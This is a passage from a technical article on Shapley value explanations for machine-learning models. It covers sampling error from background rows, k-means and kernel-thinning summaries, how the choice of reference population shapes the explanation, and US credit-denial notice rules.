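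Merrick and Taly compute a 95% confidence interval as the mean attribution plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They estimate σ from the same single-reference attributions they average, so the interval needs no further model runs.

For the model that hires only men who lift well, "good lifter" has a single-reference attribution of 0.5 against 10% of applicants, 1 against 40% and 0 against the other 50%. The mean is 0.45 and the variance is

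$$0.1\,(0.5)^2 + 0.4\,(1)^2 + 0.5\,(0)^2 - 0.45^2 = 0.2225,$$

so the standard deviation is 0.47. The 95% interval is about ±0.09 with 100 rows and ±0.03 with 1,000.

Many readers care more about which feature ranks higher than about the exact figures. The same formula works for the difference between two attributions if that difference is calculated separately against each reference. Here the difference between "good lifter" and "male" is 0.40, give or take 0.10 with 100 rows, so their order is reliable. The order of two features whose attributions differed by only 0.02 could easily reverse.

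The interval can fail when an attribution depends on a rare kind of reference. "Male" has a nonzero attribution only against women, who make up 10% of applicants. About 35% of random samples of ten applicants contain no women. In those samples every single-reference attribution for "male" is zero, so the estimate is 0 and its interval has zero width. A sample of 100 will almost always include some women, but it has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the data.

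On real data the intervals can be very wide. For the bicycle model's prediction of 210 rentals, Merrick and Taly drew 100 references and got an attribution of −10 for the hour, with an interval from −36 to 15, so they couldn't tell whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. The interval for working day ran from −1 to 12. With the full test set, the intervals narrowed, running from 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and from 0.6 to 2.0 for working day.

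The hour feature has large positive and negative attributions that nearly cancel, and this spread makes their mean hard to estimate. The interval from 100 references implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Narrowing that interval to ±5 rentals would take about 2,600 references. A trial run with 100 references is enough to make this calculation.

Models with many features have another source of random error, because software usually samples the orderings or coalitions as well. Merrick and Taly's interval covers both sources if each reference gets its own random orderings and the estimates are correct on average. With k orderings for each of N references, the variance of the result is

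$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{kN},$$

where τ² is the average variance that comes from using a single random ordering. The computing cost depends on kN, the total number of orderings. For a fixed cost the second term is fixed too, so the error is smallest with one ordering per reference and as many references as possible. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling procedure already works like this, since it draws a new ordering and a new reference each time.

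### What the software does by default

Many users of the SHAP library work with 100 background rows without having chosen that number, because the component that fills in absent features in tabular data draws a random 100 rows by default when the user supplies more. The library's sampling function also uses the same random seed unless the user changes it. Repeated runs on the same data therefore use the same 100 rows and give matching results, which hides the sampling error.

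According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library has logged a message when it subsamples the background data since version 0.52.0, released in May. The message has the level "info", which Python doesn't display by default.

SHAP's documentation for tree models recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. The page for neural networks describes 100 rows as good and 1,000 as very good, with the explanation that the variance of the estimates falls roughly as 1/√N. The standard error falls at that rate, while the variance falls as 1/N. But no number of rows is good enough for every model, because the error also depends on σ. With 100 rows, the error was ±0.09 for "good lifter", which is tolerable, but about ±25 rentals for the hour, which is too large to be useful when the attribution is around 3.

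SHAP's method for tree models computes marginal Shapley values exactly, but only for the background dataset it is given. If those rows are a random sample, the exact computation does not reduce the sampling error in estimating Shapley values for the full population.

### Redrawing the rows in hospital data

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested the usual advice on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the admissions to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, and explained its predictions for the other 30%. For each of six background sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random background datasets and recomputed the attributions with each.

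The variance of the attribution for age, summed over all explained patients, fell from 153.31 with 100 background rows to 11.21 with 1,000. Across the 21 variables, the variance fell by a factor of 5 to 23, with a median of 13. This roughly matches the factor of 10 that the standard-error formula predicts.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions over all the explained patients. To compare two rankings, they split each into quarters and checked how many neighbouring pairs of variables matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement rose from 0.432 with 100 background rows to 0.644 with 1,000. Even 0.644 is poor, because one matching pair out of four scores 0.71. The rankings agreed much better on which variables belonged in each quarter, scoring 0.868 with 100 rows and 0.924 with 1,000.

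These rankings summarise explanations for more than 13,000 patients, but explaining more patients would not remove the error, because every explanation uses the same background rows. The order was more stable in the top and bottom quarters of the rankings than in the middle two. With 1,000 background rows, agreement on order was 0.657 in the top quarter, 0.476 in the second, 0.624 in the third and 0.818 in the bottom quarter.

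Yuan and colleagues advise using as many background rows as the computing budget allows, and first timing a run with 100 rows to estimate how many that is. They tested only one dataset and one model, and didn't find an optimal number of rows.

### Five draws of 100 rows

Hwang and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026 with four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network designed for tables. They kept each trained model fixed, drew five random background datasets of 100 rows, and explained every input in a held-out fifth of the data once with each background dataset. This gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each input.

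The study used several measures because an explanation can change in different ways. One is the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions. Another compares the three features with the largest attributions in each list, ignoring signs. A third, rank-biased overlap, compares the full rankings but gives more weight to the top. For each measure, the study used simulated random explanations to decide how much disagreement would count as large.

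The share of pairs whose straight-line distance exceeded the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. This is weak evidence of stability. The threshold comes from splitting a total attribution of 0.4 at random among the features, and it is about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, so the attributions for most of them are probably too small to differ by that much.

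The rankings changed far more often. These are the results for FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

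In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 67.7% of borrowers had at least two different leading features across their five explanations. A borrower who asked for the main reason behind a prediction could get a different answer depending on which 100 rows the lender drew.

Draws from the two small datasets overlap more, but not enough to explain why the results for this dataset are so much worse. The diabetes draws took 100 of 313 training rows, which reduces the standard error by only about 17%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many attributions are small and close together, so a slight change is enough to reorder them. The data are consistent with this explanation, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test it directly. If it is right, many of the competing features were nearly tied, and it is a mistake to present one of them as the main reason.

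A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. One applicant in German Credit had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, yet two of the five runs had no feature in common among their top three:

| Feature | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
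| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

This is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend publishing ranges like these instead of the result of a single run.

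Larger backgrounds made the top three features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. The standard error should fall to a quarter over that range, so the remaining changes probably involve features with Shapley values of very similar size. The improvement wasn't always steady at the sizes in between.

Some of the disagreement may come from the sampling in Kernel SHAP, the estimation method in these tests, rather than from the background rows. Kernel SHAP could use at most 1,024 coalitions, enough for every coalition of ten features. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, so the method has to sample them. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control this sampling, and they warn against attributing all of the variation to the background.

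When the full training set is the background, all five runs use identical rows, so any disagreement between them must come from something other than the choice of rows. On the diabetes data, where the method covered every coalition, the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Other sources of disagreement are less likely to explain the 42.9% figure for Give Me Some Credit, because that dataset's ten features fit within the limit.

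Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background rows did on the two small datasets, but redrawing the rows had the greater effect on the two large ones.

Conditional Shapley values also vary between runs when the estimator relies on random draws. For FT-Transformer on the diabetes data, the leading feature differed in 5.2% of pairs with conditional values and 7.1% with marginal values. The two estimators used different settings, so the lower rate doesn't show that conditioning makes explanations more stable.

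### Summaries made with k-means

Replacing the training rows with, say, 100 k-means cluster centres seems a natural way to avoid the random error, since the centres and the attributions come out almost the same every time. Yuan and colleagues mention it as one way to make a background dataset representative.

Clustering can go wrong in the hiring example. Suppose the company condenses its applicants into two clusters. With both features coded as 0 or 1, the tightest grouping puts all the poor lifters, men and women, in one cluster and all the good lifters in the other. Four in five of the poor lifters are men, so the centre of their cluster is (0.8, 0). The version of k-means that Hwang and colleagues tested rounds each coordinate to the nearest value in the data, which turns this centre into (1, 0), a man who lifts poorly. The other centre is (1, 1), a man who lifts well. Each centre represents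 half of the applicants.

The background no longer includes any women, so the man who lifts well gets attributions of 0 for "male" and 0.5 for "good lifter", instead of the 0.05 and 0.45 that the full data give. Comparing runs would not reveal the problem, because every run that finds this grouping gives the same answer. A background of two randomly chosen applicants would give attributions that vary much more, but their average over many draws would be correct.

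Using more clusters reduces the loss of detail, but 100 clusters were not enough on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each explanation and the one based on the full training set. The average distance was between 0.026 and 0.051 for k-means, depending on the model, and between 0.006 and 0.010 for random rows. With k-means, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

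For neural networks, these distances may include other effects, because the sampled and full-data runs sometimes gave different values for the model's own output, by as much as 0.216 for FT-Transformer on this dataset. Tree models did not have this problem, but for the decision tree, k-means summaries were still much further from the full-data result than random rows were. The top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows.

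Kernel SHAP weights each cluster centre by the number of rows it represents. Permutation SHAP, another estimation method in the same library, weights all centres equally, so a cluster of ten borrowers counts as much as a cluster of a thousand. The two methods therefore estimate different quantities from the same 100 centres.

The k-means attributions are still valid as a comparison with the cluster centres, and people may have reasons to prefer a fixed, neutral background. But describing them as a comparison with the average applicant is inaccurate, because that is a different calculation.

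### Choosing rows by kernel thinning

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, propose a way to reduce the random error while keeping the full-data target. Their method, "compress then explain", selects a small set of real rows by kernel thinning. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data into halves that are as alike as possible and keeps one of them. It tries to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the full data P and the selected rows Q,

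$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{h}\big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[h]\big|,$$

which is the largest gap between the two datasets' averages for any function h in a given class of smooth functions. The class depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar two rows are. Baniecki and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, under which similarity fades smoothly with distance.

v(S) is an average over the background rows. A selection of rows that gives nearly the right average for every smooth function should therefore give nearly the right v(S) for every coalition, at least when the model is smooth. Baniecki and colleagues prove a worst-case bound of this kind for smoothed versions of the full and selected data distributions.

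Baniecki and colleagues tested kernel thinning on neural networks for five standard datasets. They treated attributions computed with the full validation set as correct, and used kernel thinning to select a background whose size was about the square root of the number of rows in that set. Compared with random samples of the same size, kernel thinning cut the average error by 20% to 45% and made the estimates about 50% more stable. For Kernel SHAP on Give Me Some Credit, the error fell by 39%. By the standard-error formula, random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows to reach the same error, which is consistent with their overall finding that thinning needs two to three times fewer rows.

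Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while computing Kernel SHAP for about 9,000 inputs with 128 background rows took half an hour. Clustering did worse in these tests. Baniecki and colleagues used k-medoids, which picks real rows as cluster centres, and it didn't consistently match the data better than random rows did.

A smaller average error doesn't necessarily stabilise the rankings. When Hwang and colleagues used kernel thinning to choose 100 background rows from Give Me Some Credit, the top feature for FT-Transformer still differed in 32.0% of pairs of runs, down from 42.9% with random rows. The distance from the full-data explanation on that dataset hardly improved, at 0.006 to 0.009 compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. On the two small datasets, the top feature changed slightly more often with kernel thinning than with random rows.

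That is hard to reconcile with the 39% reduction in error that Baniecki and colleagues found on the same dataset. The two groups used different models, background sizes and measures of error, and nobody has established which of these explains the gap. Abrupt jumps in a model's output may explain part of it. For the decision tree, thinned rows gave a different top three from the full data in 16% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. Thinning matches averages of smooth functions, so it offers little protection when the output jumps. Baniecki and colleagues also say that categorical features are difficult to handle, since the kernel needs a distance between rows and there is no obvious distance between, say, two occupations.

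## Choosing the comparison population to fit the question

The model hires only men who lift well. With all applicants as references, the man who lifts well gets attributions of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter". Half of those references are also men who lift well. The company hired them too, so comparing him with them adds only zeros to the average. Explaining why he got the job when others didn't requires comparing him with the applicants who were rejected. With only those applicants as references, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9.

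Merrick and Taly think the question being asked should generally determine the references. They object to treating the reference distribution as a technical detail, and want the person who receives the explanation to choose it deliberately.

### Why this outcome rather than that one

Merrick and Taly begin their argument by citing the view, from cognitive psychology, that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal outcomes. Someone who asks why a train arrived late wants to know what was different from the days when it arrived on time. A question of the form "why this outcome rather than that one?" is called a contrastive question.

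By the averaging theorem, each attribution is an average over comparisons with individual references. A Shapley value explanation therefore already answers the contrastive question of why the model made this prediction rather than the ones it makes for the references. This is true even if nobody had a contrast in mind and the software picked the references by default.

Different contrasts can also have different correct answers, as the hiring example shows, so even exactly computed attributions can explain the wrong contrast. Merrick and Taly conclude that the question should determine the references. They give the example of grading software that awards an essay a B+. The natural comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up. If the references were all the essays, part of the explanation would be about why this essay wasn't as bad as the very bad ones.

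The mathematical step is sound except for the conditional distribution, which the averaging theorem doesn't cover. The psychological step is less secure because it concerns surprising outcomes, and a developer who wants to know what a model has learned may have no other outcome in mind. Some researchers instead look for a neutral reference, such as an input with a neutral prediction.

### A rejected borrower at Lending Club

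Merrick and Taly tried this on their Lending Club model, assuming that the lender accepts 15% of applications. The model gave a high-income borrower a default probability of 0.28, which meant a rejection. They computed the attributions first against all applicants and then against accepted applicants only:

| References | Average prediction | New accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
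|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Three features that seemed irrelevant now account for 0.07 of a total of about 0.23. Sampling error can't explain the change, because the 95% confidence intervals were narrower than ±0.001.

The averaging theorem explains why these features don't show up in the first row. If the lender accepts 15% of applicants, 85% of the references are people it rejected. The debt-to-income ratio has an attribution of 0.03 against accepted applicants, but these comparisons contribute only 0.15 × 0.03, or 0.0045, to the overall average. The borrower's debts were apparently high for an accepted applicant but ordinary for a rejected one.

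Merrick and Taly say the first row would mislead a reader into thinking the three features were unimportant for the rejection. That seems right, although both rows rank recently opened accounts first and address second. A borrower who wanted only the top two reasons would get the same answer from either comparison.

### Comparing people with their own group

A question can also call for comparing someone only with people of a certain kind, whatever their outcome. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict whether a person would die within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with everyone in the survey, his age and sex mattered most, because many of the others were younger or female.

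An epidemiologist would be unlikely to make that comparison. When the references were older men, sex no longer had any effect, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. The man was active, which is less common among older people, so his activity set him apart from this group more than from the general population.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend forming such groups by clustering people on features that they can't change but that mean something to the reader, such as age and sex. The explanation then focuses on the other features, some of which may be changeable. They add that similar references could reduce the number of unrealistic composite inputs.

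One test of the group comparison replaced the features of older men with that group's average values, in order of attribution, and measured how well the attributions predicted the effect. Attributions computed against older men predicted it much better than those computed against everyone. But the replacement values also came from older men, so the test shows only how well each set of attributions works for comparisons with that group, not whether that is the right comparison to make.

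Matching on age and sex can also hide discrimination, just as a single reference with the applicant's own unchangeable features can.

### The nearest accepted applicants

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, consider a rejected applicant who wants to be accepted next time. They compare four background datasets:

- the whole training set, including other people the model rejects
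- training rows with the opposite label, such as borrowers who actually repaid their loans
- training rows with the opposite prediction, meaning people the model would accept
- the accepted people who are most similar to the applicant.

The first three options give every rejected applicant the same references. Albini and colleagues object that these references may have much better scores than the applicant or live in very different circumstances. For example, a customer with new accounts and no mortgage won't learn much about what to do next from a comparison with homeowners who have had accounts for decades. The fourth option answers the narrower question of why the model rejected this applicant when it accepted similar people.

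In one example, a model with two features rejects an applicant. Compared with the whole training set, the first feature counts in the applicant's favour because its value is better than the typical one. Compared with nearby accepted applicants, both features count towards the rejection, and the first counts most because the output is most sensitive to it in that region. The explanation based on the whole training set could lead the applicant to leave unchanged the feature that most needs to change.

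Albini and colleagues' method, Counterfactual SHAP, computes marginal Shapley values with the fourth background. A counterfactual is an input that is close to the explained one but gets the other decision. To find counterfactuals, they convert each feature to a percentile, add up the percentile differences between the applicant and each accepted person, and keep the 100 people with the smallest totals. They chose 100 to match the number of background rows that SHAP samples by default.

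The attributions still don't tell the applicant which way to change a feature. Suppose a model penalises both very small and very large loans. Two applicants could have the same attribution for loan size when one should ask for more and the other for less. Albini and colleagues therefore add a direction for each feature, which they call its derived trend:

$$\tau_i = \mathrm{sgn}\big(\mathbb{E}_{r}[r_i] - x_i\big).$$

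Here sgn is the sign of the difference between the references' average value and the applicant's. A trend of +1 means the applicant should raise the feature, and −1 means they should lower it. The average can be a poor guide if the references fall into two groups. If half of the similar accepted applicants borrowed 5,000 and half borrowed 25,000, their average is 15,000. Someone who asked for 14,000 would then be advised to ask for more, even though the model may not accept anyone who asks for 15,000.

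### How the benchmark scored the explanations

Albini and colleagues tested the four backgrounds with simulated applicants. Each applicant takes the top few features that count towards the rejection and changes them in the suggested directions, dividing the change among them at random and continuing in those proportions until the model accepts. The better explanation is the one that requires fewer total percentiles of change. The score is the percentage of applicants for whom Counterfactual SHAP required less change, minus the percentage for whom it required more.

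The experiments used boosted trees on three datasets, two about loans and one about wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected inputs from each. Counterfactual SHAP scored better than each of the other backgrounds on all three. Its lead tended to grow when the simulated applicants could change more features. It also led when applicants divided their effort in proportion to the attributions instead of at random. The resulting inputs were also more typical of the data, as measured by the distance to their five nearest neighbours.

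These results don't isolate the effect of the background. The other three methods had no derived trends, so Albini and colleagues gave each feature one direction for all applicants, based on its correlation with the label in the training data. Counterfactual SHAP therefore used different references and also tailored the directions to each applicant, and either could explain its lead. It may also have benefited from choosing its references by percentile distance, which is how the benchmark measured cost.

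Real applicants might not behave like the simulated ones. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to predict how people will use an explanation. Their simulation also treats every feature as changeable, including some that applicants can't change at will, such as the age of their oldest bank account.

### Letting preferences select the references

Watson (2022) argues in *Rational Shapley Values* that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why. He thinks some explanations are better than others, but none is best for every purpose. In his method, the user decides which outcome to contrast with the prediction, which features to condition on, and how the remaining features may vary. The last decision includes choosing between the marginal distribution, the conditional distribution, and a causal distribution that describes what would happen if someone changed a feature.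 Watson calls the population that fits these decisions the "relevant subspace".

One of his examples, based on German credit data, is a strong argument for choosing the contrast first. Ruth has a predicted success probability of 0.73, but the bank requires 0.74. The average for all applicants is 0.70. Comparing her with all applicants would explain why she scored slightly above average, when she wants to know why the bank turned her down.

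Watson compares her instead with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. Her job gets an attribution of +0.128 in log-odds and the size of her loan gets +0.061, so neither hurt her application. The length of her loan, about twice the average for the references, gets −0.115, and Watson suggests that she ask for a shorter loan. But her age, which she can't change, has the most negative attribution, −0.168, so the references evidently didn't match her age exactly.

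Watson goes further and lets the user's preferences and beliefs select the references. He imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical records and the same high predicted risk of diabetes progression. Bert would rather cut down on fat than on carbohydrates, and Ernie the reverse. Watson gives each of them an explanation with different references:

| Patient | Body mass index | Blood pressure | All ten features |
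|---|---|---|---|
| Bert | 94.9 | 29.2 | 146.1 |
| Ernie | 42.6 | 66.9 | 129.0 |

Bert's explanation points to his weight, for which Watson says a low-fat diet works slightly better. Ernie's points to his blood pressure, which a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers. The totals differ because the two sets of references have different average predictions. Watson doesn't describe the patients in either set, so it is hard to tell what question each explanation answers. Bert and Ernie might be better off seeing both explanations and then choosing a diet to suit their own tastes.

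To formalise the idea, Watson adds a rationality axiom to the usual Shapley axioms. Each set of attributions changes what the user believes, and the user then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The attributions are rational if no other reference population would lead to a higher expected utility. Watson states that his method is the only one that satisfies all the axioms. His proof assumes that any population with a lower expected utility must have been specified wrongly, but he defines a relevant subspace without reference to utility. The proof therefore seems to assume much of its conclusion.

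The axiom also has a more practical problem, which appears in Watson's example about COMPAS, a risk score that some US judges use in bail decisions. A young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue its makers for racial bias. Suing is worth 5 to him if the score is biased and −1 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is his probability that the score is biased, suing has an expected utility of

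$$5p - (1-p) = 6p - 1.$$

The expected utility, 6p − 1, is 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.8 at p = 0.8, where p is the defendant's confidence of winning. Watson built a model that imitates COMPAS and compared high-risk defendants with 356 young defendants who had prior offences but below-median predicted risk. With this reference group, the attributions for race differed more between Black and white defendants than they did when the reference group was all defendants. He prefers this explanation because it raises p and therefore the expected utility. But the expected utility rises with p whether or not the score is biased, so the axiom ranks an explanation higher whenever it makes the defendant more confident of winning.

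Watson anticipates the objection that users will search for references that confirm what they already believe. He replies that sometimes no data will fit the user's requirements, that results from only a few rows will be unstable and should fail a statistical test, and that users have to state their choices openly. The first two replies don't help when the user can pick a favourite from several large populations. Stating choices openly is a better safeguard, because other people can then repeat the calculation with their own references.

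### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have faced this choice for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to disclose their reasons for refusing credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which consumers should benefit from learning, for example, that they were refused because they had recently changed jobs.

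In its official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a credit scoring system to select the reasons it gives in a denial notice (*Comment for 1002.9*). Both look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to one of these.

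For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, both methods are equivalent to marginal Shapley values. If g_i(x_i) is the number of points for factor i, the attribution is

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_{r}[g_i(r_i)],$$

the applicant's points minus the references' average points. The most negative attributions are the reasons. The two methods differ only in the background dataset, and this can change the main reason. Suppose an applicant scores 75 when the pass mark is 90:

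| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 31 | 26 |
| Total | 75 | 100 | 91 |

The largest shortfall is 15 points for credit history when the comparison is with all applicants, but 10 points for length of residence when it is with those who only just passed. The lender could list either first on the notice.

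The commentary applies less clearly to a model that doesn't assign separate points to each factor, such as a large set of boosted trees. A lender that used Shapley values would presumably have to show that the results were similar to those of one of the two methods. The backgrounds researchers recommend don't quite match either method. Merrick and Taly used all accepted applicants, including those who passed easily. The references in Counterfactual SHAP have features similar to the applicant's, but their scores need not be close to the pass mark.

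The commentary also requires the reasons to relate to factors that the system actually scored, which seems to rule out listing a factor that has a conditional Shapley value but plays no part in the model. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, which leaves out the direction that Albini and colleagues consider essential. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

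Regulation B changed in 2026, but the commentary still contains the wording on the two comparisons, and none of the changes concerns the selection of denial reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on April 22 removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims over neutral practices that harm a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists the same three changes and gives July 21 as their effective date.

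Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a lawsuit against the changes on October 29.

Lenders now have less guidance on complex models. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about denial notices on May 12, 2025, one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and the other on the use of sample forms. The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation or its commentary.

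### When the question doesn't settle the choice

A rejected loan applicant may have several questions that call for different references. To find out what to change, she might want a comparison with similar people whom the lender accepted. To find out whether the lender discriminates, she might need a comparison with accepted men. An average over both groups would answer neither question well. The lender could give her two explanations, each labelled with its question, but a notice with room for about four reasons can't hold many such explanations.

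Even a single question can fit several populations. "Why did the company hire this man when it turned others away?" only says that the references should be rejected applicants. In the hiring example, there are at least three ways to choose them:

| References | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rejected women | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected men | 0 | 1 |

The person asking could describe the comparison group more specifically, but only up to a point. Someone who wants a comparison with "similar" people probably has no view on whether to measure similarity in percentiles or how many neighbours to include. Albini and colleagues found that the best number of neighbours ranged from 10 to 100, depending on the dataset.

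One way to deal with this is to compute the attributions for every population that reasonably fits the question and rely on the conclusions that hold for all of them. In the hiring example, the attribution for "good lifter" is at least as large as the one for "male" with all three populations, as it must be with any group of real applicants, but the size of the attribution for "male" varies.

The argument also assumes that whoever selects the references wants to answer the recipient's question. Merrick and Taly would leave the choice to the recipient, but the lender usually has the data and runs the software. The lender also faces a complaint if the reasons look bad. In the scorecard example, a lender could calculate the reasons both ways and send whichever list seemed less likely to cause trouble. Researchers have shown that a biased choice of background rows can hide a model's reliance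 on a sensitive feature.

Recipients have interests too, like the defendant considering a lawsuit, so letting them choose the population doesn't make the choice neutral. Either side would find it harder to pick a convenient answer if it had to commit to a population before seeing any attributions, and then disclose it. The commentary on denial notices doesn't require lenders to do either. An applicant who reads "credit history" on a notice can't tell whether the lender compared her with everyone who applied or only with those who barely passed.

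## Arguments for one correct reference

If the right reference depends on the question, whoever runs the software can pick a convenient question. A reference that was correct for everyone would prevent this. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem doesn't identify one, because it assumes the reference has already been chosen. Sarpong and Commey hold that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions. Researchers have still defended particular references on the grounds that they carry no information, have a neutral prediction, follow from causal reasoning or score best in tests.

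### An input that carries no information

The closest equivalent to an absent player would be a feature value that contains no information for the model, and people often assume that black is such a value for images.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows why an all-zeros reference can be a poor choice. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. An all-zeros reference describes a patient with a fatal blood sugar reading. If a patient whose prediction is being explained had the same reading, blood sugar would get zero attribution, even though it would be the main reason for the high predicted risk.

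Black pixels can also carry information. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where low intensities can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing, which is a sign of disease. A black reference matches the recording in those regions, so they get almost no attribution.

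Another approach is to choose a baseline that is uninformative to the model rather than to a human viewer. *Best of both worlds* (2021) calls the notion of an uninformative baseline fuzzy and lists six versions for images: black, white, noise, the average image, the median image, and an image chosen to make the model as uncertain as possible. Only the last depends on the model's output. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave an image classifier pictures made entirely of common baselines, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them. They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping images similar to the training data. They propose generating an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive, which eases the trade-off but gives each network its own reference.

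Geiger and colleagues require a reference that gives a neutral output, is medically plausible and is close to the explained input. For a diseased patient, this is roughly the same scan without the disease. They generate such scans with two kinds of image model. This is a sensible comparison for a doctor, but it answers the question "why diseased rather than healthy?" and gives every patient a different reference.

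Some models have no uninformative input. The model that hires only men who lift well outputs 0 or 1 for every applicant, so no single applicant gives an output between the two. An average over many applicants can represent not knowing a feature's value, but as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, someone must then choose a distribution instead of a single baseline.

### A point on the decision boundary

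*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a baseline for which the model predicts a neutral value, meaning the threshold that separates one decision from the other. For a lender that rejects everyone with a default probability above 0.2, the neutral value is 0.2. The attributions then add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the threshold, which is easy to interpret.

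Many inputs usually have the neutral prediction. A higher income can offset a higher debt, so with continuous features there are infinitely many combinations that land exactly on the threshold. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down with a rule they call fairness, which puts every feature at an equally favourable percentile. For a model that applies one increasing function to a weighted sum of the features, the candidates are

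$$x_j(p) = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0,\\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if } \theta_j \le 0,\end{cases}$$

where θ_j is the weight of feature j and C_j^{-1}(p) is the value below which a share p of the data lies. If a credit score rises with income and falls with debt, the candidate for p = 0.6 has an income at the 60th percentile and a debt at the 40th. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the output continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must cross the threshold somewhere. If the function is strictly increasing, it does so only once.

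However, the decision maker sets the threshold. Two lenders could buy the same model and set different thresholds, and the same applicant would get different attributions from each. Izzo and colleagues see this as an advantage because the explanation fits the way the model is used, but it means that the same reference isn't correct for every user of the model.

The fairness rule also has drawbacks. It sets each feature separately, so the resulting person may have a combination of values that no real person has. It requires continuous features, so it can't be used in the hiring example. For networks with hidden layers, Izzo and colleagues apply the rule backwards through the layers. This produces several baselines instead of one, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of layers.

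They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets and on credit card records with 23 features. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline always brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. Confidence ends at zero by construction, because the baseline is chosen to have a prediction of 0.5, which leaves a two-way classifier undecided. In a separate test, they replaced the most important features with their averages, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The neutral baseline did best on the credit data, but references drawn from the data did best on the simulated data.

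### Real rows with average predictions

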